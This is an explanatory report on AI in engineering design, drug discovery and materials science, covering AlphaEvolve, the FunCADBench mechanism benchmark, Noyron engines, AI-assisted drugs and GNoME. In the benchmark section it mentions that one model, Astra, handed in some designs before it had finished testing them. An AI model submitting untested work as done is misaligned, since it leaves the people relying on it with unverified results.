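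Suppose ten numbers describe an airfoil's shape and two others give its lift and drag. Many shapes will give the same lift and drag, so there is no single answer to calculate. The method adds eight random numbers to the lift and drag so that both lists have ten, then trains a neural network that can convert either list into the other. To get a design, the engineer enters the desired lift and drag, and the software draws eight random numbers. Each new draw yields a different airfoil with roughly the same performance, in a fraction of the time a new search would take. The engineer can then choose the one that is easiest to make.

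The network will return a shape for any request, even for an airfoil with negative drag, which is physically impossible. De Campos and colleagues therefore estimate the uncertainty of each answer so that the system can reject such requests. They also use a surrogate model to display the predicted airflow around each design, and they require conventional simulation for final designs in high-stakes work. The generator and the surrogate learned from the same kind of data, so without that simulation, an error they share could go unnoticed.

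### Evolutionary search over programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve designs algorithms through a process that resembles natural selection. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. A language model trained on a great deal of code rewrites parts of some of the better programs. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program, and the high-scoring programs become material for the next round.

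Some mathematical problems have nearly perfect evaluators. One old problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve set a new record in 11 dimensions with an arrangement of 593 spheres. If each sphere has a radius of 1, anyone can check the arrangement by confirming that the outer spheres' centres are all exactly 2 from the central sphere's centre and at least 2 from each other. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that, across more than 50 open problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent.

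Google DeepMind says most of these experiments took only hours to set up. Elsewhere the evaluator has been much harder to write. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible because an open problem in mathematics usually comes with a way to score answers, whereas people with a practical problem often find out what they forgot to specify only when a useless answer scores well.

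*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend entirely on Google's own models.

### Agents that use CAD and simulation

Language-model agents can now design and revise physical parts. The agent writes a program that builds a shape in computer-aided design (CAD) software. The agent then sends the shape to a simulation, reads the results and revises the program. Berger and colleagues gave agents load-bearing parts to design, such as a small arch bridge. They wrote 20 problems, each with five sizes and five forces, for 500 combinations. Each part had to have a safety factor (the material's strength divided by the highest stress) between 2 and 5.

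With feedback from finite-element analysis, 49 of 83 designs (59.0 per cent) fell in that range. When the agents could judge a part only by how it looked, 6 of 27 did (22.2 per cent), and most of the others were far stronger than necessary. A model that cannot calculate stress apparently adds material as a safety margin. Passing one test was also a poor predictor of passing the others. Of the designs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, 85.7 per cent extended outside the permitted space.

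Machines with moving parts are harder to test, because different mechanisms can do the same job. An alarm clock driven by a falling weight needs its weight raised, while a spring-driven one needs winding, so a test written for the first would wrongly fail the second. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FunCADBench, a benchmark of 46 families of mechanism, from hinged toolboxes and scissors to coin sorters and music boxes. Each task specifies what the machine must do but not which mechanism to use. A second agent then adapts the test to the design, for example by identifying a winch's handle and the point where the load hangs. A program simulates the machine and checks the original geometry for overlapping parts. A design succeeds only if it passes every check.

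Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each model had one attempt per family and three hours of working time. Of the 46 tasks, 34 were solved by at least one model. All four models solved most of the simple tasks, but even Fable, the strongest, solved only five of the 15 that Zhang and colleagues rated highly complex. The models did worst on mechanisms that depend heavily on contact between parts that engage, slide, lock or release.

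Zhang and colleagues also varied how much help Astra and Grok received with testing:

| What the agent had | Astra, tasks solved | Grok, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Full set of tests, but only "pass" or "fail" as feedback | 0 | 8 |
| Full set of tests with detailed feedback | 22 | 19 |
| The same, without being able to see images | 20 | 18 |

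Agents with access to a simulator still produced faulty designs, because the tests they wrote missed part of the job. Astra ran a clock's timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and tested its striker separately, but never checked that someone could set the alarm, let it ring and stop it while the clock kept time. In the finished design, a gear wheel collided with the alarm lever. With structured tests and detailed feedback, Astra solved 22 tasks instead of 8. The zero for "pass" or "fail" feedback makes detailed feedback look somewhat more valuable than it is, because Astra handed in some of those designs before it had finished testing them.

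Detailed feedback helped Fable fix its gripper design. The gripper passed a short test, but when the simulation repeated the grasp, the jaws missed the object because it had tipped over after its release. The force on the second grasp was 0 newtons, and the task required 10. Fable widened the contact pads and the support, and lowered the maximum input force. The next version held the object with 14.4 newtons on the second grasp.

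More attempts also helped. Grok solved 36 tasks when it had up to eight attempts at each and could read the records of earlier attempts. None of the four models had solved six of those tasks in a single attempt, so the total solved across the two settings is 40. The limits therefore depend partly on how many attempts a model gets. With only one run per task, a gap of two or three tasks is also weak evidence that one model is better than another.

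All these successes came in simulation, which simplifies how the parts interact. For example, it can replace the contact between individual gear teeth with a formula that links the two shafts. Zhang and colleagues warn that whether real parts slide or jam can depend on manufacturing tolerances and on friction and contact, which the simulation only approximates. The models failed most often on contact between parts, which is also where passing in simulation is the weakest evidence that a design would work in reality. The tests also leave out some of the devices' functions. The nail clipper has to close its edges to the right gap but does not have to cut a nail, and the piston pump is tested without fluid. Astra set up the final tests for every model's designs, including its own, although a fixed program determined the results.

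The researchers printed and assembled a few of the designs, including a two-digit counter and a gravity-driven timer, and filmed them working. They did not measure what share of the designs that worked in simulation would also work when built. Most of the 46 families are familiar devices that must have appeared many times in the models' training data. FunCADBench therefore tests whether a model can design a working machine of a known kind from scratch, but not whether it can invent a new kind.

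### Designs that Google uses

AlphaEvolve's clearest practical effects are inside Google, which owns the problem, the evaluator and the machines that run the solution. Its best-known result is a short rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. According to Google DeepMind, by May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. The rule is ordinary readable code that engineers can inspect and correct, which probably made it easier to adopt than a neural network.

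AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), by removing unnecessary bits. Google accepted the change only after verification confirmed that the circuit still did exactly the same calculations. In software, AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, but total training time fell by only 1 per cent. These figures imply that the calculation originally took up about a twentieth of the training time.

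Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later uses of the system. Google now regularly uses it to design TPUs, and the next generation includes a circuit that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls counterintuitive. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20 per cent the extra data that Spanner, a Google database, writes to storage. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

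These are Google's own figures, and some are less impressive than they look. FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4 per cent and saves more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If both figures are for the same routes, those routes total roughly 145,000 kilometres a year, which one or two long-haul lorries could cover. Google also does not say how much its engineers would have gained from the same effort with older methods. The 0.7 per cent saving is more persuasive than most of the others because it was sustained, in a system that skilled people had already worked on for years.

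That missing comparison was central to the dispute over AlphaChip, an earlier Google system. AlphaChip arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory, so that the wires between them stay short and uncrowded. It learns by placing blocks one at a time and receiving a score for the finished layout. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) reports that AlphaChip took hours rather than months to produce TPU layouts fit for manufacture. According to the same review, Nvidia has used a similar approach to design arithmetic circuits for production graphics chips, reducing their area and improving their performance.

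Google published the AlphaChip method in *Nature* in 2021 and claimed that its chip layouts matched or beat those of human experts. In 2023 a team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s, often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier chips that the method relies on, had used far less computing power and had tested it on older chip technology.

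If Google is right, the San Diego team tested a weakened version of AlphaChip. The dispute is hard to settle from published evidence because Google's chip designs are secret, so outsiders cannot run the full version on them. Google manufactured the layouts, which shows that they were good enough to build. But how much difference AlphaChip made depends on whether its layouts were better than those a well-tuned conventional optimiser would have produced, and manufacturing them does not show that.

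### Noyron's rocket engines

The Dubai company LEAP 71 has gone further than FunCADBench in turning computer-generated designs into hardware. Its program, Noyron, encodes physical laws, engineering rules and the limits of metal 3D printers. An engineer enters performance targets such as thrust, and the program calculates an engine geometry that should meet them.

The best-documented test firing was of a copper engine that burns kerosene and produces 5 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust, enough to lift about half a tonne. *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test* reports that it worked on the first attempt. Airborne Engineering, the British company that ran the test, separately confirms the thrust and a long-duration burn. LEAP 71 has since fired two 20 kN methane engines. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that they went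 from specification to ignition in under three weeks, a figure that comes only from the company.

One of those two engines was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike instead of through a bell. This keeps the engine efficient over a wider range of air pressures, but the spike is hard to cool because it sits in the hot gas. LEAP 71 had already fired a copper aerospike, and 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines* says the test succeeded on the first attempt. A summary on the forum Hacker News, a weak source, mentions cooling trouble in the spike and eroded copper. If that is correct, the test succeeded in that the engine lit and ran, but the engine was not yet fit to fly.

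The company's own claims vary too. In an interview with 3D ADEPT Media, co-founder Lin Kayser said it had tested a new engine every four weeks and each one had worked. In a report by the trade journalist Davies, the company claimed only that Noyron gets kerosene engines right first time and was "close" to doing so with methane. That claim followed tests of engines with between 1.5 and 7.5 kN of thrust.

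LEAP 71's largest finished engine is an aerospike designed for 200 kN of thrust. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* reports that a Shanghai manufacturer printed the metre-tall engine as a single piece in 289 hours and exhibited it at a trade fair. Aspire Space (2026), which plans to use the engine in a spacecraft, announced in March that the first firing would take place later in the year, so the engine's thrust has not yet been measured. A 2,000 kN design was undergoing manufacturing checks when Davies wrote. Success with small engines is limited evidence that large ones will work, because large combustion chambers are more prone to violent pressure waves. The designers of the Saturn V's main engines needed years of test firings to cure this problem.

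Whether Noyron counts as AI depends on the definition. DEVELOP3D quotes the company's slogan for it, "the first AI that builds machines". Kayser contrasts it with ChatGPT, saying that Noyron consists of algorithms, physics, logic and rules, and always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can trace a bad design to its cause and fix it. Fast Company Middle East says that the company does not use generative AI, but still calls Noyron an AI tool. A summary of Fast Company's *This AI can think like an engineer* says that Noyron fine-tunes itself with machine learning. Noyron could both follow fixed rules and use machine learning if it uses test data only to adjust some of the numbers in those rules.

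In the 1980s, most computer scientists would have called a program of coded expert rules AI. Today the word usually refers to systems that learn from data, and by that definition Noyron is mostly conventional software. Its engines are therefore good evidence that known engineering, written as code, can generate new designs quickly, but they provide little evidence about what learned models can invent. The phrase "without human intervention", from press material that Digital Engineering 24/7 reproduced, is also misleading, since people wrote the rules, chose the targets and examined the engines after firing. The Exploration Company, a European space firm that has licensed part of Noyron for five years, will verify and test every resulting design itself.

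### How to judge whether a design is new

Patent examiners check that an invention differs from everything already public and that the difference would not be obvious to someone skilled in the field. The second test is harder to pass for designs made by shape-generating software, and it helps to ask whether a design is new in its shape, its principle or its function.

Most of the designs above are new shapes based on known principles. Engineers have tested aerospikes since the 1960s, so Noyron's contribution is the particular geometry and the speed of producing it. Much of AlphaEvolve's practical work also improves on known methods, which can be more useful in practice than finding a new principle. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), researchers used it to speed up a form of encryption that lets computers process data without decrypting it. They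 steered the system towards better use of the chip and away from new algorithms. The time for one central operation fell from 10 milliseconds to 4, and two others became 1.18 and 1.3 times as fast.

New principles are rarer, and people can easily disagree about them. AlphaEvolve's best-known candidate is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 (7 × 7). AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which Google DeepMind presents as an improvement on the best method known for that case.

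But Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48. It uses the identity

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂.

Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. Winograd's identity computes each entry with two multiplications, which makes 32. The terms *a*₁*a*₂ and *b*₁*b*₂ recur throughout a row or column, so they add only 16 more, for a total of 48. The identity works only if *a*₂*b*₂ equals *b*₂*a*₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. His method therefore doesn't work on large matrices treated as grids of smaller ones, while Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's do. AlphaEvolve's result is new for uses that need this property, but for matrices of ordinary numbers it takes as many multiplications as Winograd's method from 1968.

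Records like these are still the clearest test of whether a language model has produced something new, because a model cannot have copied an answer that beats every published one. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in 75 per cent of its mathematics problems, but it may have rediscovered some of those solutions and partly reproduced others from its training data. The same may also be true of a mechanism from FunCADBench, and nobody has yet compared the successful designs with existing machines to see how much they differ.

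None of these systems has come up with a new function. People asked for the engine, the clock and the faster multiplication, and wrote or approved the tests that defined success. They had to, because the search scores designs against a purpose that must be set before it begins. A search may still produce a design with an unexpected use, but somebody has to notice it, because the score measures only how well the design serves its intended purpose.

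## Have AI-designed medicines and materials reached people?

AI has helped bring a few medicines to patients, and its best-proven benefit came from finding a new use for an old pill. No regulator has yet approved a medicine for which AI chose both the biological target and the molecule, although one such drug entered its final stage of trials in September 2026. Materials are further behind. Laboratories have made some that AI proposed, but the best-known projects do not seem to have led to a product yet.

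### Where AI enters drug discovery

Drug discovery usually begins with a target, most often a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers then look for a molecule that changes what the target does, and modify it until it is potent, stable in the body and reasonably safe. AI can choose the target, screen existing compounds, suggest a new use for a known drug, or design a new molecule, which is the only one of these tasks that counts as novel design.

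Choosing the target carries most of the medical risk. If a protein plays no part in the disease, even a molecule that blocks it perfectly will not help anyone, and researchers often find this out only when patients take the drug. Designing a better molecule for a proven target is safer, but rivals are usually working on the same target, so patients gain less from any one success.

Reusing a known drug is the quickest route to patients, because a factory already makes it and doctors know its side effects. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI used software to search a database of links between drugs, genes and diseases for a possible COVID-19 treatment. They proposed baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, which they thought would calm inflammation and make it harder for the virus to enter lung cells. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, 12 per cent of about 4,100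 hospital patients who took baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent of about 4,000 who received only the usual care. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved baricitinib for adults in hospital with COVID-19 in May 2022.

Baricitinib saved those lives, but it is hard to say how many would have been lost without the software. Doctors were already trying other anti-inflammatory drugs on COVID-19 patients, and someone would probably have tested baricitinib anyway. The drug also seems to have worked mainly by calming inflammation, which was the less surprising half of the proposal. Still, an early suggestion is very valuable in a pandemic, even if it brings a trial forward by only a few months.

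AI played very different parts in three newer drugs:

| | Rentosertib | Zasocitinib | Mprosevir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Plaque psoriasis | Mild to moderate COVID-19 |
| Target chosen by | AI | People | People |
| Source of the molecule | Generative AI | Mostly physics-based calculation | A physical library, with AI ranking the finalists |
| Patients in main completed trials | 71 | Nearly 3,000 | 1,350 |
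| Status in October 2026 | Phase 3 under way | FDA decision due in early 2027 | Conditional approval in China |

### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs, and existing drugs can slow but not reverse it. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the company's PandaOmics software identified a protein called TNIK as a target, and its Chemistry42 software generated and refined a molecule that blocks it. Cancer researchers had already made TNIK inhibitors, but Zuojun Xu, who leads the Phase 3 trial, says in a later Insilico Medicine statement (2026) that nobody had previously linked the protein to fibrosis.

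The Phase 2a trial compared three dosing schedules with a placebo in 71 patients over 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (mL) in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on the placebo.

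Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, so these averages are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals in the trial paper, published in *Nature Medicine*, are 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60-milligram group and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo group. The averages differ by 118.7 mL, and combining the margins of error (√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130) gives a range of roughly −11 to 248 mL for the true difference. This is encouraging for so small a trial, but it does not rule out that the drug has no effect on lung capacity.

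The Phase 3 trial should settle the question. Insilico aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, give them rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and compare how fast the two groups lose lung capacity. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase 3 if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030. If rentosertib works, its counterfactual effect could be large, because few if any rivals would have tried targeting TNIK for this disease.

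### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, which the Japanese company Takeda bought for $4 billion, blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals in psoriasis. The evidence for the drug is far stronger than for rentosertib. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports the results of two Phase 3 trials. After 16 weeks, skin had cleared completely in 33.4 and 25.2 per cent of patients on zasocitinib, compared with 0.7 and 1.1 per cent on a placebo and 2.9 and 4.3 per cent on apremilast, an older pill.

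Those comparisons make the drug look a little better than it is, because doctors already have better pills than apremilast, such as Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, which also blocks TYK2. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in over 35 per cent of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. Sotyktu's rate was therefore about 14 per cent at most, so at least 20 more patients in every 100 had clear skin with zasocitinib.

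Zasocitinib's gain over the newest rivals may be much smaller. The FDA has already approved Johnson & Johnson's Icotyde, which works on a different target and cleared the skin of up to 32 per cent of patients at 16 weeks. Alumis reports that its own TYK2 drug did so for more than 40 per cent, though at 24 weeks. Differences between trials make such comparisons unreliable, as Fierce Biotech warns. If the drugs prove about equally effective, zasocitinib's advantage will be convenience. Patients take it once a day, with or without food, whereas they must take Icotyde on an empty stomach and the Alumis drug twice a day. Takeda expects the FDA's decision on zasocitinib in the first quarter of 2027.

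BioSpace calls zasocitinib "AI-designed", but whether it is depends on what counts as AI. Nimbus Therapeutics developed the molecule with Schrödinger, a software company best known for using physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. To compare two similar molecules, the software gradually changes one into the other in a simulation, once in water and once inside the protein, and calculates the energy each change requires. If the change requires 3.0 kilocalories per mole in water but only 1.6 in the protein, the second molecule's binding is stronger by 1.4 kilocalories per mole, which means it binds about ten times as tightly. Chemists can use such results to decide which molecules to make.

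That calculation needs no neural network, so it is scientific computing by the definition Manso and colleagues used. Schrödinger also uses machine learning, so the label is not entirely false. But zasocitinib is much better evidence for physics-based simulation than for generative AI. People chose the drug's target, which was already well known, so the drug is not evidence that AI can find targets.

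### Mprosevir

Mprosevir blocks 3CLpro, an enzyme that the coronavirus uses to cut its newly made protein chains into working parts. 潮新闻's *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports more than 100 projects targeting this enzyme worldwide by the end of 2025. The drug's developers, at Westlake University in Hangzhou, started with a DNA-encoded library of 49 billion compounds, each attached to a strand of DNA that identifies it. They mixed the library with the enzyme, kept the compounds that stuck to it and read their DNA.

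A compound that sticks to an enzyme may still be useless as a drug, because it attaches to the wrong part of the enzyme or sticks to almost any protein. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that the library experiment left more than 100 promising candidates, which an AI model cut to nine within days. Six of those nine worked well in tests.

Nobody made and tested the rejected candidates, so six successes out of nine can't show how much better the model did than chance or a chemist's judgement. The experiment also narrowed the field far more than the model did. It reduced 49 billion compounds to about 100, a factor of roughly 490 million, and the model then reduced those to nine, a factor of 11. The model saved chemists from making some 90 compounds, but mprosevir was already in the library, so AI helped to select it and did not design it.

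Even the selection may have owed less to AI than the news reports suggest. *Development of Highly Potent Noncovalent Inhibitors of SARS-CoV-2 3CLpro* (Hou, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) describes a Westlake search for drugs against the same enzyme in a library of the same size. The researchers ranked the hits by docking, which calculates how well a molecule fits into a protein's pocket, and made five compounds, four of which were potent. This looks like an earlier account of the same project, though the numbers differ. The accounts do not necessarily conflict, because some docking programs use neural networks, but docking is decades older than the current wave of AI.

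Huang Jing, one of the developers, told 刘 (2026, *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市*) that AI also helped choose the conditions for the library experiment. The team then spent two years trying to improve the molecule, retraining its models on new experimental results, and found nothing better than its original choice. 潮新闻 presents this as success on the first try, but it could equally mean that the models were not very good at finding improvements.

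The developers say the drug took three and a half years from discovery to the end of its trials. BiotechHunter's *Phase III Clinical Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of WPV01*, which uses the drug's earlier code name, dates the Phase 3 trial between June and September 2023. China's regulator gave conditional approval about three years later, and the three-and-a-half-year figure doesn't include that wait.

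By then patients had alternatives, including Xiannuoxin, which blocks the same enzyme. China conditionally approved it in January 2023, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Two Chinese Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Drugs Conditionally Approved for Marketing* (2023). Patients take Xiannuoxin with ritonavir, a booster that interacts badly with many common medicines. Mprosevir does not need ritonavir, which should matter to older people who take several other drugs. But medicines of this type have only a modest effect on mild illness. *Efficacy and safety of 3CL protease inhibitors* pools ten trials with 8,511 patients and reports a rate of recovery about 18 per cent higher than on a placebo.

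Mprosevir is still a working drug with a new chemical structure, and it will help some people. Huang, who is more cautious than the headlines, says AI already cuts the cost of finding new drugs but has not transformed drug development as a whole, partly because companies tend to use it for one isolated step.

### Do AI-derived drugs succeed more often?

Companies publicise their successful drugs, so individual examples cannot show whether AI improves the odds of success. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* by Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) is the best-known attempt to count failures as well, and it covers trials completed by the end of 2023. The historical averages below come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021).

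| Phase | AI-derived drugs that succeeded | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 68–97% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 28.9% |

Phase 1 mainly tests whether people can tolerate a drug, and Phase 2 gives the first serious indication of whether it treats the disease. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that AI helps chemists make molecules with low toxicity and good absorption, which is plausible because past experiments provide plenty of data on these properties. The figures provide very little evidence about whether AI picks better targets. The confidence interval for Phase 2 is so wide that the true success rate could be less than half or more than twice the historical average.

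If both rates held up and AI-derived drugs passed Phase 3 and regulatory review at the usual rates (57.8 and 90.6 per cent), about 18 per cent of those that entered trials would reach the market (0.875 × 0.40 × 0.578 × 0.906), compared with 7.9 per cent of all drugs. That would more than double the success rate, but there are good reasons besides the small samples to doubt the comparison.

The AI-derived drugs include old drugs with new uses, which are likely to pass a safety test because people have taken them before. Many of the others act on proven targets. Young companies that depend on investors also have a strong reason to push a drug into the next phase when a large company might have dropped it. The Phase 2 success rate is based on only ten drugs, so the choice of which drugs count as AI-derived can change it. Excluding one success would lower the rate from 40 to 33 per cent (three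 of nine).

The failures include some of the field's most celebrated early projects. In 2020 the press hailed DSP-1181, from the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo, as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. The partners dropped it after Phase 1. BenevolentAI, which had been right about baricitinib, tested its own eczema ointment, BEN-2293, and announced in 2023 that it was safe but relieved itching and inflammation no better than a placebo. Recursion, an American company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, found a possible treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. Early results suggested that the drug shrank the lesions, but longer follow-up did not confirm this, and the company abandoned it in 2025. As is typical of failed drugs, the last two were safe enough but did not do what their developers hoped.

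### Co-Scientist and Robin

Some newer systems propose hypotheses as well as molecules. *Nature* published papers on two of them, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, in 2026. Co-Scientist is a group of language-model agents that propose ideas, criticise them and rank them in simulated debates. Scientists have tested its proposals about leukaemia, liver scarring and bacterial genetics.

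Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, and several of them killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One was binimetinib, which doctors use against melanoma. Doctors had already tried it on patients with one form of this leukaemia, in a small trial published in 2019, and few had responded. A drug that kills cells in a dish may therefore not help patients. To treat liver scarring, Co-Scientist suggested three types of drug that affect how cells control their genes, and two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. A specialist who spoke to *New Scientist* was unimpressed because researchers already knew that such drugs act against scarring.

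The result from bacterial genetics attracted the most attention. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. They found that the DNA, packed in its own protein shell, uses tails from various viruses, and each type of tail lets it enter different bacteria. Before publishing this, they gave the question to Co-Scientist, and after two days it ranked the same explanation first.

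However, the team had already published a paper in 2023 showing that these shells can take tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist could draw on it. Penadés told *New Scientist* that the parts of the answer were all in print and that the system had put them together. Other researchers could have done so but apparently had not, so this was a real contribution. But comparing the system's two days with the team's years isn't a fair comparison, because the team spent much of that time on experiments testing the idea.

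Robin handles more of the research cycle. It reads the literature, proposes experiments and analyses the results, while people do the laboratory work. Its developers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear debris, and picked a first set of drugs to test. One of these drugs, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, did well, so Robin looked for similar drugs and chose ripasudil, an eye drop that Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma. In further tests, ripasudil made the cells clear more debris.

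FutureHouse says that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease. That may well be true of this particular drug, but other researchers had already studied ROCK inhibitors in the same type of eye cell, so the idea was close to earlier work. The evidence comes only from cells, so it cannot show that the drops would protect anyone's sight. Because ripasudil is already on the market, a clinical trial could start much sooner than one for a new molecule.

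Credit is even harder to assign when an AI system has seen a research group's unpublished results. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*New York Times*, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, Claude's counterfactual effect is whatever it added to those findings, plus any time it saved. That could be a lot or almost nothing, and only a detailed record of who knew what and when could show which.

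### GNoME and the A-Lab

Arguments about novelty started earlier in materials science. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 stable enough to be promising candidates for synthesis.

A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose the lowest-energy mixture of known compounds has an energy of −0.50 electronvolts per atom. A new crystal at −0.53 should be stable, while one at −0.45 could lower its energy by breaking up into the mixture. GNoME generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, among other methods, and used a neural network to estimate their energies. It checked the most promising candidates with slower quantum-mechanical calculations, then retrained the network on the results.

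The calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero. It does not show how to make the crystal or whether it would be useful. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, examined a sample of the predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of any compound that was new, credible and useful. Many were trivial variations on known materials, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which rules out most practical uses. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed out that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals by the time the paper appeared. That is good evidence that the stability predictions are often right, but it does not show that the crystals are useful.

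On the same day, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at the University of California, Berkeley, and the nearby national laboratory described the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays. Software interprets the X-ray pattern and, if the target compound has not formed, proposes another recipe. The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and that the compounds were new.

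*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that the lab had not made any new materials. The most common problem was disorder. In a crystal where iron and manganese atoms can occupy the same positions, for example, a prediction might place them in strict alternation, which makes the compound look new. In the furnace, the atoms often fill those positions at random, producing a disordered material that chemists have known for years. The two materials can have very similar X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues thought this explained about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

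Ceder conceded that a human expert could analyse the X-ray data better than the A-Lab's software, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did run for 17 days and produce many of the intended compositions, which supports that narrower claim. But the A-Lab could not reliably identify what it had made. This is a serious fault in a laboratory meant to work without people, because the software bases its next recipe on the last result.

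### Materials since 2025

Later systems partly address the complaint about usefulness by letting researchers specify a property they want. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in January 2025, starts from a random arrangement of atoms and gradually refines it into a crystal with the requested property. The team requested a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to being squeezed) of 200 gigapascals. Its laboratory partners made one of the proposed materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15 per cent below the target.

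That is a respectable result for a property requested in advance, but again the material may not have been new. In a critique of MatterGen later in 2025, the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the sample was a disordered compound that other chemists had reported in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, MatterGen retrieved a suitable known material rather than inventing one, though an engineer might still be happy with it.

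A few companies have moved closer to practical use. In December 2024 Orbital Materials, a start-up that designs materials with AI, and Amazon's cloud business announced plans for a pilot, starting in 2025, that would use a new material to capture carbon dioxide at a data centre. Such a filter must absorb and release carbon dioxide thousands of times without degrading and be cheap to make by the tonne, and calculating the crystal's energy doesn't test either requirement.

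## Does AI in research show up in measured innovation?

Scientists who use AI publish more than those who don't. Programmers who use it write far more code, but the increase in finished software is much smaller. There is little sound evidence on how AI has affected invention inside companies. The best-known study on this reported large gains in new materials and patents, but the author's university has disavowed it.

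### What theory predicts

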